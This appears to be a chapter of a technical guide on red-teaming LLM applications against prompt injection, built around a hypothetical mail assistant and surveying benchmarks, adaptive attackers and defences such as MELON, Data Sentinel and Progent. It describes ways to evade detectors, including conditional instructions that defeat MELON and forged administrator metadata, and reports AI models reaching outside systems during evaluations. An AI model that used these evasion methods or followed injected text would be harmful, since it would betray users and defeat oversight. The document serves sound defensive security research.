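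The test data also affect the results. In the LLMail-Inject contest, GPT-4o-mini was hardest to attack when the assistant had only two emails to summarise. Length may not be the whole explanation, because the attacker's email was also the last thing the assistant read. Still, a tester who puts only three messages in the mail assistant's mailbox may miss attacks that work in a full one. Ordinary mail also contains many legitimate instructions, such as a landlord's request to sign on page four. If the invented mail has none, a defence that ignores every instruction in a message will seem to have no drawbacks. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses, includes helpful instructions from third parties to make the test more realistic.

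The tester also has to invent the user's requests. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested five types of attack on agents that use business software. Three types exploited something the user had left vague, for example by changing who receives a summary. The other two conflicted with explicit limits in the request, such as an instruction to update only the description, and succeeded at most 2% of the time on any model. A tester who writes only careful requests would therefore miss weaknesses that a hurried real user exposes. In the mail assistant, a user who types the office address is much safer than one who tells the assistant to find it in the landlord's message.

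Permissions cover both what the application may do and what the attacker may change. Making either broader than in the real system creates weaknesses that the real system doesn't have. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) point out in *GPT-Red* that a real attacker may control part of a web page but not the format in which the search tool returns it. Their attacker model, GPT-Red, could change only a single tool response or a few unimportant files, and programs and language models rejected attacks that broke such rules. Permissions narrower than the real ones hide weaknesses. If the mail assistant's test account can send mail only within one company, the test can't reveal that the assistant would send the lease to a stranger.

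Real systems usually also have safeguards that are not part of the design, such as spam filters, spending limits and detectors for injected text. Leaving these out makes attacks look more successful than they would be. Wallace and colleagues say this of one of their own evaluations, which ran without system-level mitigations. Dingeto and Leeney tested a detector they had trained by taking scenarios in which an attack had succeeded and repeating the same attack text with the detector in place. On three models, the success rate fell from 86–88% to 10–11%. The attacker could not adapt to the detector, so the detector probably gives less protection against a determined opponent. A tester may leave such safeguards out to measure what the design itself contributes, but the resulting success rate is not an estimate for the real system.

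The tester should check that the build can do its job before attacking it. A broken application can look secure because it can't carry out the attacker's instructions either. In the LLMail-Inject contest, one defence replaced the spaces in incoming mail with a short random string. When the assistant ran on Phi-3, a fairly small open model, and had many emails to read, almost no attacks succeeded. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that Phi-3 couldn't understand the altered text. They treat the results for GPT-4o-mini, which remained useful with the defence in place, as more realistic.

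### The underlying model

Testers may want to replace the underlying model with a small one that is cheaper and runs on their own computers, but this can change the results considerably. Dingeto and Leeney ran eight models on the same 215 scenarios with the same tools. Attacks succeeded 32% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 79.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 81% on Gemini 3 Flash. Replacing Sonnet with Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company, would have more than doubled the success rate. The percentages are probably too high, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which an attack had at least partly worked on Haiku. They rely on the ranking of the models instead, though choosing scenarios this way may also have made Haiku look weaker relative to the others.

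A replacement model also affects which attacks the attacker finds. GCG, one of the methods Hofer and colleagues tested, needs access to a model's internals and changes an attack piece by piece, which usually leaves near-gibberish around the instruction. In their tests, attacks that GCG had developed on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, worked 25% or 36% of the time on Qwen3-32B, a larger model of the same family, depending on whether GCG had fitted them to one task or to many. The attacks worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

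If a tester had used Qwen3-4B in place of GPT-5, nearly all of the successful attacks would have been false alarms, and the tester would have missed real weaknesses. Hofer and colleagues attacked GPT-5 directly with a second method, TAP, in which a language model writes and revises the attacks. Under 5% of the attempts worked, but with attacks designed to work across many tasks, at least one of four independent runs succeeded in 30% of the test cases. Messages claiming a system administrator's authority often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt but mostly failed on GPT-5, where the successful attacks fitted in with the user's request.

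Wallace and colleagues saw something similar when they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models. They tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight, and the attacks did not always work. The attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

However, some attacks carry over quite well to other models. After the LLMail-Inject contest, its organisers took attacks that people had written against Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini and tried them on models not used in the contest. The attacks made GPT-4o send the unauthorised mail 58% of the time, GPT-5 mini 47% and GPT-5, with its reasoning set to high, 23%. They worked 32% of the time on Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. Attacks from earlier benchmarks had succeeded against it less than 5% of the time. Many of the contest's attacks read like ordinary work emails, which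 may be why they carried over better than GCG's gibberish. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two studies used different tasks and selected their attacks differently.

Repeating old attacks is therefore an easy way to find weaknesses that two models share, but it can't show that a new model is safe. The test build should use the same model version as the real system, and when the developers change the model, the attacker should search for attacks again from the beginning.

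### Real accounts, programmed tools and imitation by a model

The mail assistant needs a mailbox, which the tester can supply in three ways. One is to open an account with a real mail provider under an invented name and fill it with invented messages. This is the most realistic option, because the messages arrive in the provider's own format and after passing its spam filter. It is also slow, and the tester has to restore the mailbox after every attack because something left over from one may help the next. The provider may close an account that keeps receiving attacks, and any mail the assistant sends will really be delivered.

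The second option is to write a program that imitates the mailbox. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four environments this way: an office suite, a team chat, a travel agency and a bank. The office suite's inbox, calendar and cloud drive, for example, are ordinary data structures in memory. The agent reads and changes them through tools, and the four environments have 74 tools in total. The researchers wrote the environments' contents by hand or had language models draft them, and inspected everything the models wrote.

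Some places in the data, such as the body of an email, are slots for the attacker's text. Each of the 97 user tasks has a function that checks whether the agent completed it, and each of the 27 attacker goals has one that checks whether the attacker succeeded. These functions can compare the environment before and after the run, so they can detect a money transfer or a sent email without using a language model as a judge. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases. In 2024, the attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and adding a detector lowered this to 8%.

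A program like this is fast, easy to reset and the same for every attacker, but it can reveal only failures its developers made possible. The original AgentDojo had no command line, for example, so an attack could not make an agent run malicious code there. An extended version in the US government's data catalogue, *agentdojo inspect*, adds a command line and tasks to test for this, as well as attacks that steal data in bulk. AgentDojo also places the attacker's text where the agent is sure to read it, whereas a real attacker may first have to get a message noticed among thousands. Dingeto and Leeney imitate a wider range of tools, from 24 business services such as Gmail and Salesforce. The agent sees the same tool descriptions that the real services provide, but the data are invented.

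The third option is to have a language model simulate the tools, as the 2023 benchmark ToolEmu does. When the agent calls a tool, the model makes up a plausible response, so nobody has to program the mailbox, and a tester can try out an unusual tool by describing it. ToolEmu measures how agents handle vague instructions from users. Debenedetti and colleagues object that the approach is unsuitable for prompt injection, because an injection might fool the simulating model too. In the mail assistant, the model simulating the mail server would have to read the attacker's message to deliver it, and might then report that the assistant had sent the lease to the attacker when it had not. ToolEmu also uses a language model to score the results, and an injection might fool that model as well.

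Even without an attacker, a model imitating a tool may invent behaviour that the real tool doesn't have. ToolEmu therefore used human reviewers to check whether the failures it found were realistic. This check can remove false alarms, but it does not find missed weaknesses, because the reviewers look only at failures that occurred. Imitation by a model is best used for a first look at a design, before anyone has written the code, and followed by tests on a programmed version to confirm what it finds.

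### A mail assistant under public attack

The LLMail-Inject contest is a useful model for testing the mail assistant because it imitated the whole route from an incoming email to a harmful action. A simulated user asked an assistant a fixed question. A search program fetched relevant messages from a database of invented mail, to which the contestant had added one email, and the assistant could call a tool that sends mail. The contestant won if the assistant used the tool to send a particular word to a particular address. At the hardest of the four levels, the mail had to contain a confidential profit forecast from another message. The organisers, most of whom worked at Microsoft, chose email because attacks through it have worked on real applications. In 2025, for example, Microsoft reported a vulnerability of this type in its own Copilot assistant.

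The assistant had four possible defences. The first marked the untrusted text and told the model not to obey instructions in it. The second was Microsoft's commercial injection detector. The third was a language model prompted to flag attacks. The fourth, TaskTracker, looked for changes in a model's internal activity after it read the mail. Some versions of the assistant combined all four. The organisers adjusted the detectors to flag less than 5% of harmless text.

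The first round ran from December 2024 to February 2025, with 40 combinations of level, defence and underlying model. The second ran in March and April 2025, with 24. In total, 839 people submitted 461,640 attacks, of which 208,095 were distinct. Contestants knew in general how the defences worked and could see which steps each submission had completed, but not the assistant's answers. The results of the first round were as follows.

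| Stage reached | Submissions |
| --- | --- |
| Submitted | 371,000 |
| The search program fetched the email | 362,000 |
| No detector flagged it | 180,000 |
| The assistant called the mail tool | 7,200 |
| The address was right | 6,100 |
| The content was right too | 3,000 |

Less than 1% of submissions succeeded from start to finish. The organisers also recorded what the assistant would have done with the 183,000 emails that a detector flagged, and in 21,400 cases it would have sent exactly the mail the attacker wanted. A test build without detectors would have counted about 24,000 successes from the same submissions, eight times as many as the complete system. The assistant called the tool for 19% of the flagged emails but only 4% of the others, which suggests that making an email inconspicuous often made it less effective. A build without detectors would not have revealed this difficulty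 for attackers.

These percentages depend on effort as well as skill, since a team could send hundreds of variations of one idea. The organisers therefore also measured the share of teams that eventually solved each version. At the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried got past the text-based detector, 32% got past the language model that flagged attacks, and 17% got past all the defences together. In the second round, nobody got past the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had changed several of them at once, so it is unclear which change helped.

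The contest was a narrow test of a complete application. It had one tool and one kind of harmful action, and the imaginary user always asked the same question within each level. The organisers accepted these limits so that they would collect enough attacks on each version.

### The vending machine

Wallace and colleagues tested whether an attack developed on an imitation of a system would work on the system itself. Vendy, an AI agent made by Andon Labs, ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It talked to customers in Slack, tracked stock, changed prices and ordered new products according to budget and demand. The attacker was GPT-Red, a model OpenAI had trained by having it compete against models that defended themselves.

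The researchers gave GPT-Red a description of Vendy, a simulation to practise on and three objectives. It had to reduce the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price allowed; get Vendy to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50; and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red tried many messages on the simulation and revised them. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), the simulated agent closely resembled the real one, and GPT-Red could see which tools it called.

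GPT-Red then attacked the real Vendy and achieved all three objectives. Its message included invented metadata that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI says it disclosed the vulnerabilities and that new safeguards were being tested.

The attack worked on both systems, which shows that an attacker can prepare on an imitation without knowing everything about the real system's model or code. But the experiment covered only one system and three objectives, so we can't infer from it how often attacks carry over in general. None of the objectives involved going below the minimum price, so the experiment didn't test whether that limit would hold.

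Hofer and colleagues found that claims of authority mostly failed against GPT-5 in AgentDojo. Such claims may have worked on Vendy because an agent that runs a shop sometimes gets instructions from administrators through the same channel as messages from customers. If so, the simulation was useful because it copied how messages reached the agent and how the agent could tell who had sent them. This also matters for the mail assistant. If the real system gets the sender's name from the mail server but the test build lets it appear anywhere in the text, a forged message from the landlord may work on the test build and fail on the real system.

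### Keeping the test isolated

GPT-Red's messages reached a live system because the researchers chose to allow it. In most tests, nothing the attacker or the test build does should have any effect outside the test. The attacker model attempts harmful actions, and if it succeeds, the models in the test build will attempt them too. The mail assistant's outgoing server therefore only records messages, and its mailbox should contain no real passwords or private documents. Attack texts should be kept out of shared inboxes and public pages, where another assistant might read and follow them.

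The isolation must also contain the models under test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) report that AI models gained access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations that year. A model might not follow an instruction to stay inside the test, so the network and the computer running the test have to enforce the limits. The attacker should also have no access to the program that records the results, because otherwise the attacker could report a success that never happened.

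Isolation makes the test build less realistic. An assistant that normally searches the web can only search saved pages, and a payment tool has to use a pretend bank. These replacements mostly hide weaknesses, since they remove routes that an attacker could use. A tester can restore some realism by adding imitation services inside the isolated network, such as a pretend attacker's web server that records any private data it receives.

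## What the attacker may know, and why attacks must be fitted to the design

Before the attacker model starts on the test build, the tester has to decide how much information to give it and what to let it do. These choices can affect the result as much as the defence does. In one experiment using the same underlying model, a defence failed in 23% of scenarios against a standard attack text and in 95% against an attacker that had information about how the defence worked and could revise its text.

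### The parts of a threat model

A threat model should state the attacker's goal, knowledge, powers and budget, and what the attacker sees in response to an attack. A threat model for the mail assistant might look like this.

| Part | Mail assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | A private document, or a passage copied from one, reaches an address that the user neither typed nor indicated by naming someone in the address book |
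| Knowledge | The design, the code, every prompt and the model in each role; the kinds of request users make, but not the exact request or what is in the mailbox |
| What it can change | The subject, body, attachments and displayed sender name of up to three messages; not the user's request, the code or other people's mail |
| What it sees | On a practice copy, the plan, the reader's answers and the checker's verdicts; in the final trial, only mail that arrives at the attacker's own address |
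| Budget | 500 runs on the practice copy, then ten in the final trial |

The goal covers two cases that the short formula left unclear. A pasted paragraph of the lease counts as the document, and "reply to Maria" counts as naming an address if Maria is in the address book.

The test includes a practice copy because an attacker can't see inside a stranger's mailbox but can often rehearse elsewhere. If anyone can buy the assistant, he can open his own account and send himself mail. If the design is public, he can build a copy and watch every part of it.

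An attack's success can depend heavily on what the attacker knows about the request. Hofer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows the exact task from one who knows only what sort of task to expect. To imitate the less informed attacker, they used TAP to develop reusable attacks on sample tasks from three of AgentDojo's environments, then tried them in the fourth, travel booking. There, the attacks remained nearly as effective against Qwen3-4B but never worked against GPT-5.

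Feedback from the model also helps the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) attacked models that write out their reasoning before they act, and varied whether the attacker could read it. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 73% of scenarios when its reasoning was hidden and in 61% when it was visible. For the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, the figures were 100% and 92%.

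### Access to the model

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a target model. With full access, often called white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), can observe its internal activity and can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output. With access to scores, the attacker can only submit text and see the probability the model assigned to each possible output. With access to outputs, the attacker sees only the final text or verdict.

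Suppose the mail assistant's checker blocks two versions of an attack. An attacker who sees only outputs learns that both failed. An attacker who also sees scores might learn that the checker gave the first version a 99% probability of being an attack and the second 60%, and so choose to keep improving the second.

An attacker may have more access to one part of an application than to another. The main model may run on its developer's servers while the filter in front of it is a small model that anyone can download and study. In tests of filters, Nasr and colleagues gave one of their automated attackers the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict.

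Full access to a model helps an attacker less than one might expect, so a tester who gives the attacker only the outputs is not necessarily testing against a weak opponent. In Hofer and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, TAP attacks, which used only outputs, worked about 45% of the time, against 24% for GCG, which used the model's internals. GCG did about as well when they replaced its calculated changes with random ones. Nasr and colleagues also consider methods like GCG unreliable for language models and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text.

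An attacker may know how an application works without having access to its models. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key has to stay secret, and users can change a key much more easily than a whole system. More generally, Kerckhoffs's principle means that a defence should withstand an attacker who knows its design. Hofer and colleagues follow this principle by assuming that the attacker knows the agent's prompt templates, its tools and the format of its tool calls.

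For the mail assistant, this means giving the attacker model the plan and the prompts at the start. The attacker still can't edit the code or read the user's mail. It also doesn't use part of its budget discovering the checker, which a real attacker might find over several months.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker changes to suit a particular defence, unlike the fixed attacks in a benchmark. "The Attacker Moves Second", by Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, criticises developers for mostly testing their defences with fixed attacks from earlier research. Others used general search programs with small budgets and didn't adjust them to the defence. The title means that the developer has to settle on a defence before the attacker studies it. Nasr and colleagues released the paper in October 2025 and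 presented it in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference.

Nasr and colleagues used four versions of the same attack loop. Each proposes some attack texts, scores them by trying them on the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates whatever produces the next proposals.

- The gradient attacker was GCG. In its original form, GCG takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a suffix of only 20 tokens (short pieces of text). They used it against one defence.
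- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that had five tries at each case, with feedback after each one. Training then strengthened the habits that had scored well.
- The search attacker kept a pool of attack texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro read some earlier attempts with their results and wrote new ones. Another model rated each attempt from 1 to 10, because a bare success or failure would not have shown which failures were close. The search had up to 800 queries per scenario.
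- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them which defence, if any, was in place.

For each defence, the researchers picked the attackers they thought most likely to succeed and usually used the same benchmark as the defence's developers, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited the scoring.

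The twelve defences belong to four families. Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting sets trusted text apart with special markers, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, adds a passage that a program has tuned to prevent harmful answers. The reinforcement-learning attacker beat RPO in 98% of cases, and the gradient attacker did so in 96%.

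Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, and StruQ, a defence against prompt injection. Its attacks on StruQ mostly used text that imitated the developer's instructions. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, and the search attacker raised this to 96%.

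Four of the defenses are filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The other two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on information the attacker is not supposed to have.

Seven of the twelve defences can be added to any model, and Nasr and colleagues tested them on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios. For each defence, the table shows the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, with Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 Mini as the agent, and the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

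| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini | Search attack, Gemini | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
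| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who tested a new filter with that attack on that model would have measured a perfect score even if the filter did nothing. On Gemini, the fixed attack would have made PIGuard and MELON look like complete solutions.

The search attack succeeded less often on GPT-5 Mini, and Spotlighting, PIGuard and Model Armor seem to have made the model somewhat harder to attack. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these rates too, but they did not test this. They ran the search once per scenario and say that results vary a lot between runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

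### Filters, combined filters and people

PIGuard withstood the search best, but Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it in place. Many of the texts that got past the filters read like routine office procedure, such as a note that company policy requires an extra step. A filter that doesn't know what the user asked for can't block such a note without also blocking a good deal of ordinary mail.

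Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past several filters combined, though they give no separate success rate for the combinations. This fits the earlier point that one can't simply multiply the filters' miss rates. An attacker who can see which filter blocked a message can keep the wording that gets past one filter and change only what triggers another. He needs more attempts when there are more filters, but he never has to get past them all at once by luck.

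The contestants beat every challenge in the human contest. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, the search succeeded in 69%, and each was beaten by at least one person.

The comparison favors the human contestants, because it sets one run of the search program against often hundreds of people. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. Still, testing only with the program would have missed weaknesses in nearly a third of these scenarios.

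### MELON and other defences that keep a secret

MELON is the hardest of these cases to judge, because its developers could object that the attacker knew too much. It runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. Suppose an email tells the agent to forward the user's tax return, and in the ordinary run the agent obeys and calls the mail tool. Summarising doesn't involve sending mail, so if the agent makes the same call in the other run, the instruction must have come from the email, and MELON flags it.

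With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the search attacker succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about how MELON works. By chance, it found texts that made the agent carry out the attack only when the user's real request was present. Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacker the MELON paper and implementation details. It soon began writing conditional instructions, which told the agent to carry out the attack during the real task but do something harmless if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

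Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defence to have a secret as long as it works like a key: there are too many possible values to guess, the defender can replace it if it is stolen, and the attacker cannot succeed without it. MELON's substitute request does not meet the last condition. The attacker only needs to know that there is a second run, which is part of the design, and can succeed without the request's exact wording. Changing the wording would probably not help much, because the attacker can write a conditional instruction that names the real task and tells the model to treat any other task as the test.

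Data Sentinel does have a proper key, a secret string, but the attacker got past the defence in every case. The defence gives a detector model the untrusted text and an instruction to ignore that text and repeat the string. If the detector fails to repeat the string, Data Sentinel treats it as hijacked by the text. The reinforcement-learning attacker scored higher when the detector repeated the string, so it learned to redefine the user's task instead of replacing it. An agent that was supposed to sort messages by sentiment sorted them into spam and normal mail, while the detector still repeated the string.

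A developer whose defence depends on a secret should therefore test it against attackers who know the secret and attackers who don't. Only the first result still holds after someone publishes the design. For MELON on Llama, secrecy lowered the attack success rate by 19 percentage points, but most attacks still worked.

Something similar applies to Armstrong's old suggestion of enclosing untrusted text between random strings. If the mail assistant used it, the tester could tell the attacker everything except the strings and have the code choose new ones for every request. The attacker then couldn't fake the end of the enclosure, but it could still mislead the reader with text inside the enclosure, even without knowing the strings.

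### Whether real attackers are this capable

The case for testing this way depends on the assumption that real attackers adapt, can find out how a defence works, and have the resources for a long search.

People adapt their attacks when they can see the results. ChatGPT's users kept inventing new jailbreaks, and the LLMail-Inject contestants could rework an email after each failure. Nasr and colleagues argue from the history of computer security and from the attacks that experts still post on social media, not from records of crimes against LLM applications. An attacker who plants text in a stranger's email may learn nothing when it fails. He can adapt only if he has somewhere to practise, so the assumption that attackers adapt is more likely to hold for a product that anyone can buy than for a tool that one company uses internally.

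An attacker can often find out easily how a defence works, because researchers publish their methods and companies document theirs. The attacker may also be able to extract material hidden in an application. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that made Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with default safety settings, reveal every secret the testers had embedded. Gemini and GPT-5.4 revealed all of them within ten rounds. A company might keep an internal tool's design secret for longer, but the results for the twelve defences don't depend much on the attacker knowing the design. The contestants did not know which defences they faced, and the search attacker beat MELON in most scenarios before it had access to the MELON paper.

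Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it delays an attacker. They contrast ciphers, which current technology lacks the computing power to break, with defences that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day. Their own attacks needed far less computation than that. Successful searches against undefended Gemini took a median of 13 queries. The median was 20 when MELON defended Gemini and 110 when it defended GPT-5 Mini, the highest for any combination of model and defence. In Hofer and colleagues' experiments, a TAP run took a little over half an hour.

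Computing is cheap enough, then, but the attacker may have few attempts on the victim. Somebody who receives 110 strange emails will probably notice. Without a practice copy, the attacker may get only a few tries, and the number of tries makes a large difference. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent under adaptive attack. The success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Which rate is relevant depends on the threat model, and none of them means much without the number of attempts.

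A company might object that few of its attackers will run a search program, and that most will copy a text from a web page, try it once and be stopped by a filter. Nasr and colleagues largely agree. They say that filters are easy to install and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, which makes them a useful but limited part of a defence. Their contest gives the objection some support. With MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, the share of submissions that succeeded fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. But with PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8%, so these shares probably also reflect who took part and how hard they tried.

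The objection justifies installing a filter, but it is a poor reason to test the filter only with old attacks. A developer can write a threat model in which the attacker knows nothing about the defence, uses published texts and gets one try. A fixed benchmark is the right way to test the claim that the filter stops this attacker. But that claim is narrow, and it may not stay true for long, because people who copy attacks will copy a new one as soon as somebody skilled publishes it.

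### Defences tested with adaptive attacks in 2026

Adaptive attacks had beaten published defences before Nasr and colleagues' paper. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues had bypassed eight defences against indirect injection earlier in 2025, with attacks that succeeded more than 50% of the time against each. In 2026 more researchers used such attacks, and defences that depend on a model's judgement continued to do badly. *PIArena* (2026), which presents a platform for comparing defences, reports that attacks revised using feedback did significantly better than fixed ones against nearly all the defences.

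The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is sometimes smaller than in the 2025 results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the best defences against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded up to 50% of the time. Nasr and colleagues had mostly reached higher rates against the same three. The models, tasks and attackers all differed between the two studies, and readers can't judge how strong an attacker was from the word "adaptive" alone.

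Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran one of the most demanding tests. Sixteen copies of an attacker model shared notes and a total of 320 attempts per scenario. The goal was always a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session, so the target model couldn't resist just by recognising that the action was dangerous. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, Argon itself withstood 150 attempts in 87% of the 100 scenarios and all 320 in 66%. None of the other six models withstood all 320 in more than 10% of scenarios, and four did so in only 1%.

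By contrast, Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks reused from a public contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. The harmless goals, rather than the adaptation, may explain part of that difference. The researchers had also switched off the Gemini models' usual safeguards, so the results apply to the models, not the products. In a smaller test with the safeguards on, they used a different attacker and only 25 attempts, and broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

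The defences that worked best in 2026 enforced a rule in ordinary code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* covers nine set-ups and more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that didn't fail was a program that checked each answer before the user received it, and no secret got through in 15,000 attacks. This task suited code unusually well because the testers knew in advance which secrets to protect. The mail assistant's code can similarly compare an address with a list, but it can't easily tell whether a paragraph reveals something private.

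Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, in which code checks every tool call against a list of permitted actions. A language model writes the list and can extend it as the agent works. They attacked that model by presenting the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already approved. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and did a sample of tasks from three AgentDojo environments.

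| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, attack aimed at its list-writing model | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The attack designed for Progent did slightly worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording was less persuasive to the agent, which the attack had to fool as well as Progent. They call the attack weak and the result preliminary. They work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, so they have an interest in its success.

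Their attack was fitted to the design, but it was a single template that nobody revised after it failed. The attacker that beat MELON in 76% of scenarios knew nothing about the design but could revise its text hundreds of times. The success rate reached 95% when the attacker both knew the design and could revise its text. None of these tests used such an attacker against Progent. Narisetty and colleagues also mention an attack they did not try, which would reach its goal using only actions that the rules already permit.

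The same gap exists for CaMeL and other designs that fix the plan before reading anything. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out because in most of their scenarios no attack could have worked, however it was worded. They recommend testing such designs on tasks in which the agent's actions depend partly on what it reads.

For the mail assistant, that means including the request to send the lease to the address in the landlord's last message, because an attacker can forge that message and supply a different address. The forged message contains no instruction to the assistant, so a filter that looks for instructions won't catch it. An attacker model given the design can derive this attack from the plan, but one given only the usual injections may keep sending commands to a reader that has no tools.

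## Using a language model as the attacker

An attacker model may be an ordinary chatbot that a tester asks for one malicious email, or a model that a company has trained specifically to break other models. The second kind can find several times as many weaknesses as the first, so a tester who reports that no attack on the mail assistant worked has to say which attacker they used and how it searched for attacks.

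The idea of using a language model as the attacker predates ChatGPT. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had one model write questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to pick out the offensive answers. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, credit the 2022 paper with three ways of getting attacks from a model: asking for them, training the model on examples, and training it by reinforcement learning.

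### Asking once and asking many times

The simplest attacker gets a description of the goal and writes one attack. For the mail assistant, the tester would describe the planner, reader and checker to the model, then ask for an email that gets the lease sent to an outside address. This takes almost no effort, and a strong model's first idea can be fairly good. Wallace and colleagues found that single attacks by GPT-5.5, written without access to the target, worked about as often as attacks people had written for a contest.

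The tester can also ask for many attacks and try them all. If each had the same chance p of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n works would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 15, this is 14%. The attempts aren't independent, though, because a model that gets the same request 15 times may keep returning to a few ideas. If the checker detects one forged company policy, it will probably detect the next four.

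### Learning from failed attempts

An attacker that sees how the target responded can change its approach. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much this helps in 21 scenarios where the target model does an office or technical task and the attacker controls part of its input. In one scenario, the target decides whether a conference should accept a paper, and the attacker writes the authors' reply to the reviewers.

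Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models five times per scenario, for a total of 945 battles. Each battle lasted up to 15 rounds. After each round, the attacker received the defender's response and the scoring program's feedback. The defender retained no context from earlier rounds.

In the first round, the attackers never succeeded against Opus or GPT-5.4 and succeeded in 1% of battles against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, they had beaten Opus in 7.9% of battles, GPT-5.4 in 9.5% and Gemini in 16.8%. Jain and colleagues give a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%, in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The rates were still rising when the battles ended, so longer battles would probably have produced more successful attacks.

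The increase might come only from having fifteen tries instead of one. To check, Jain and colleagues repeated three of the scenarios with attackers that could not see their earlier attempts or the responses. These attackers won none of 36 battles, while attackers that could see the history won 13 of 36 in the same number of rounds. The difference is still clear without two doubtful wins, in which the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired.

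Attackers also win less often when the defender remembers earlier rounds. In another comparison, they won 57% of battles against defenders that started afresh each round and 31% against defenders that remembered. The mail assistant should start afresh for each attempt if the attacker rehearses on a practice copy, because his failed emails never reach the victim's mailbox. If he sends all his attempts to the victim, the old emails should stay in the mailbox during the test.

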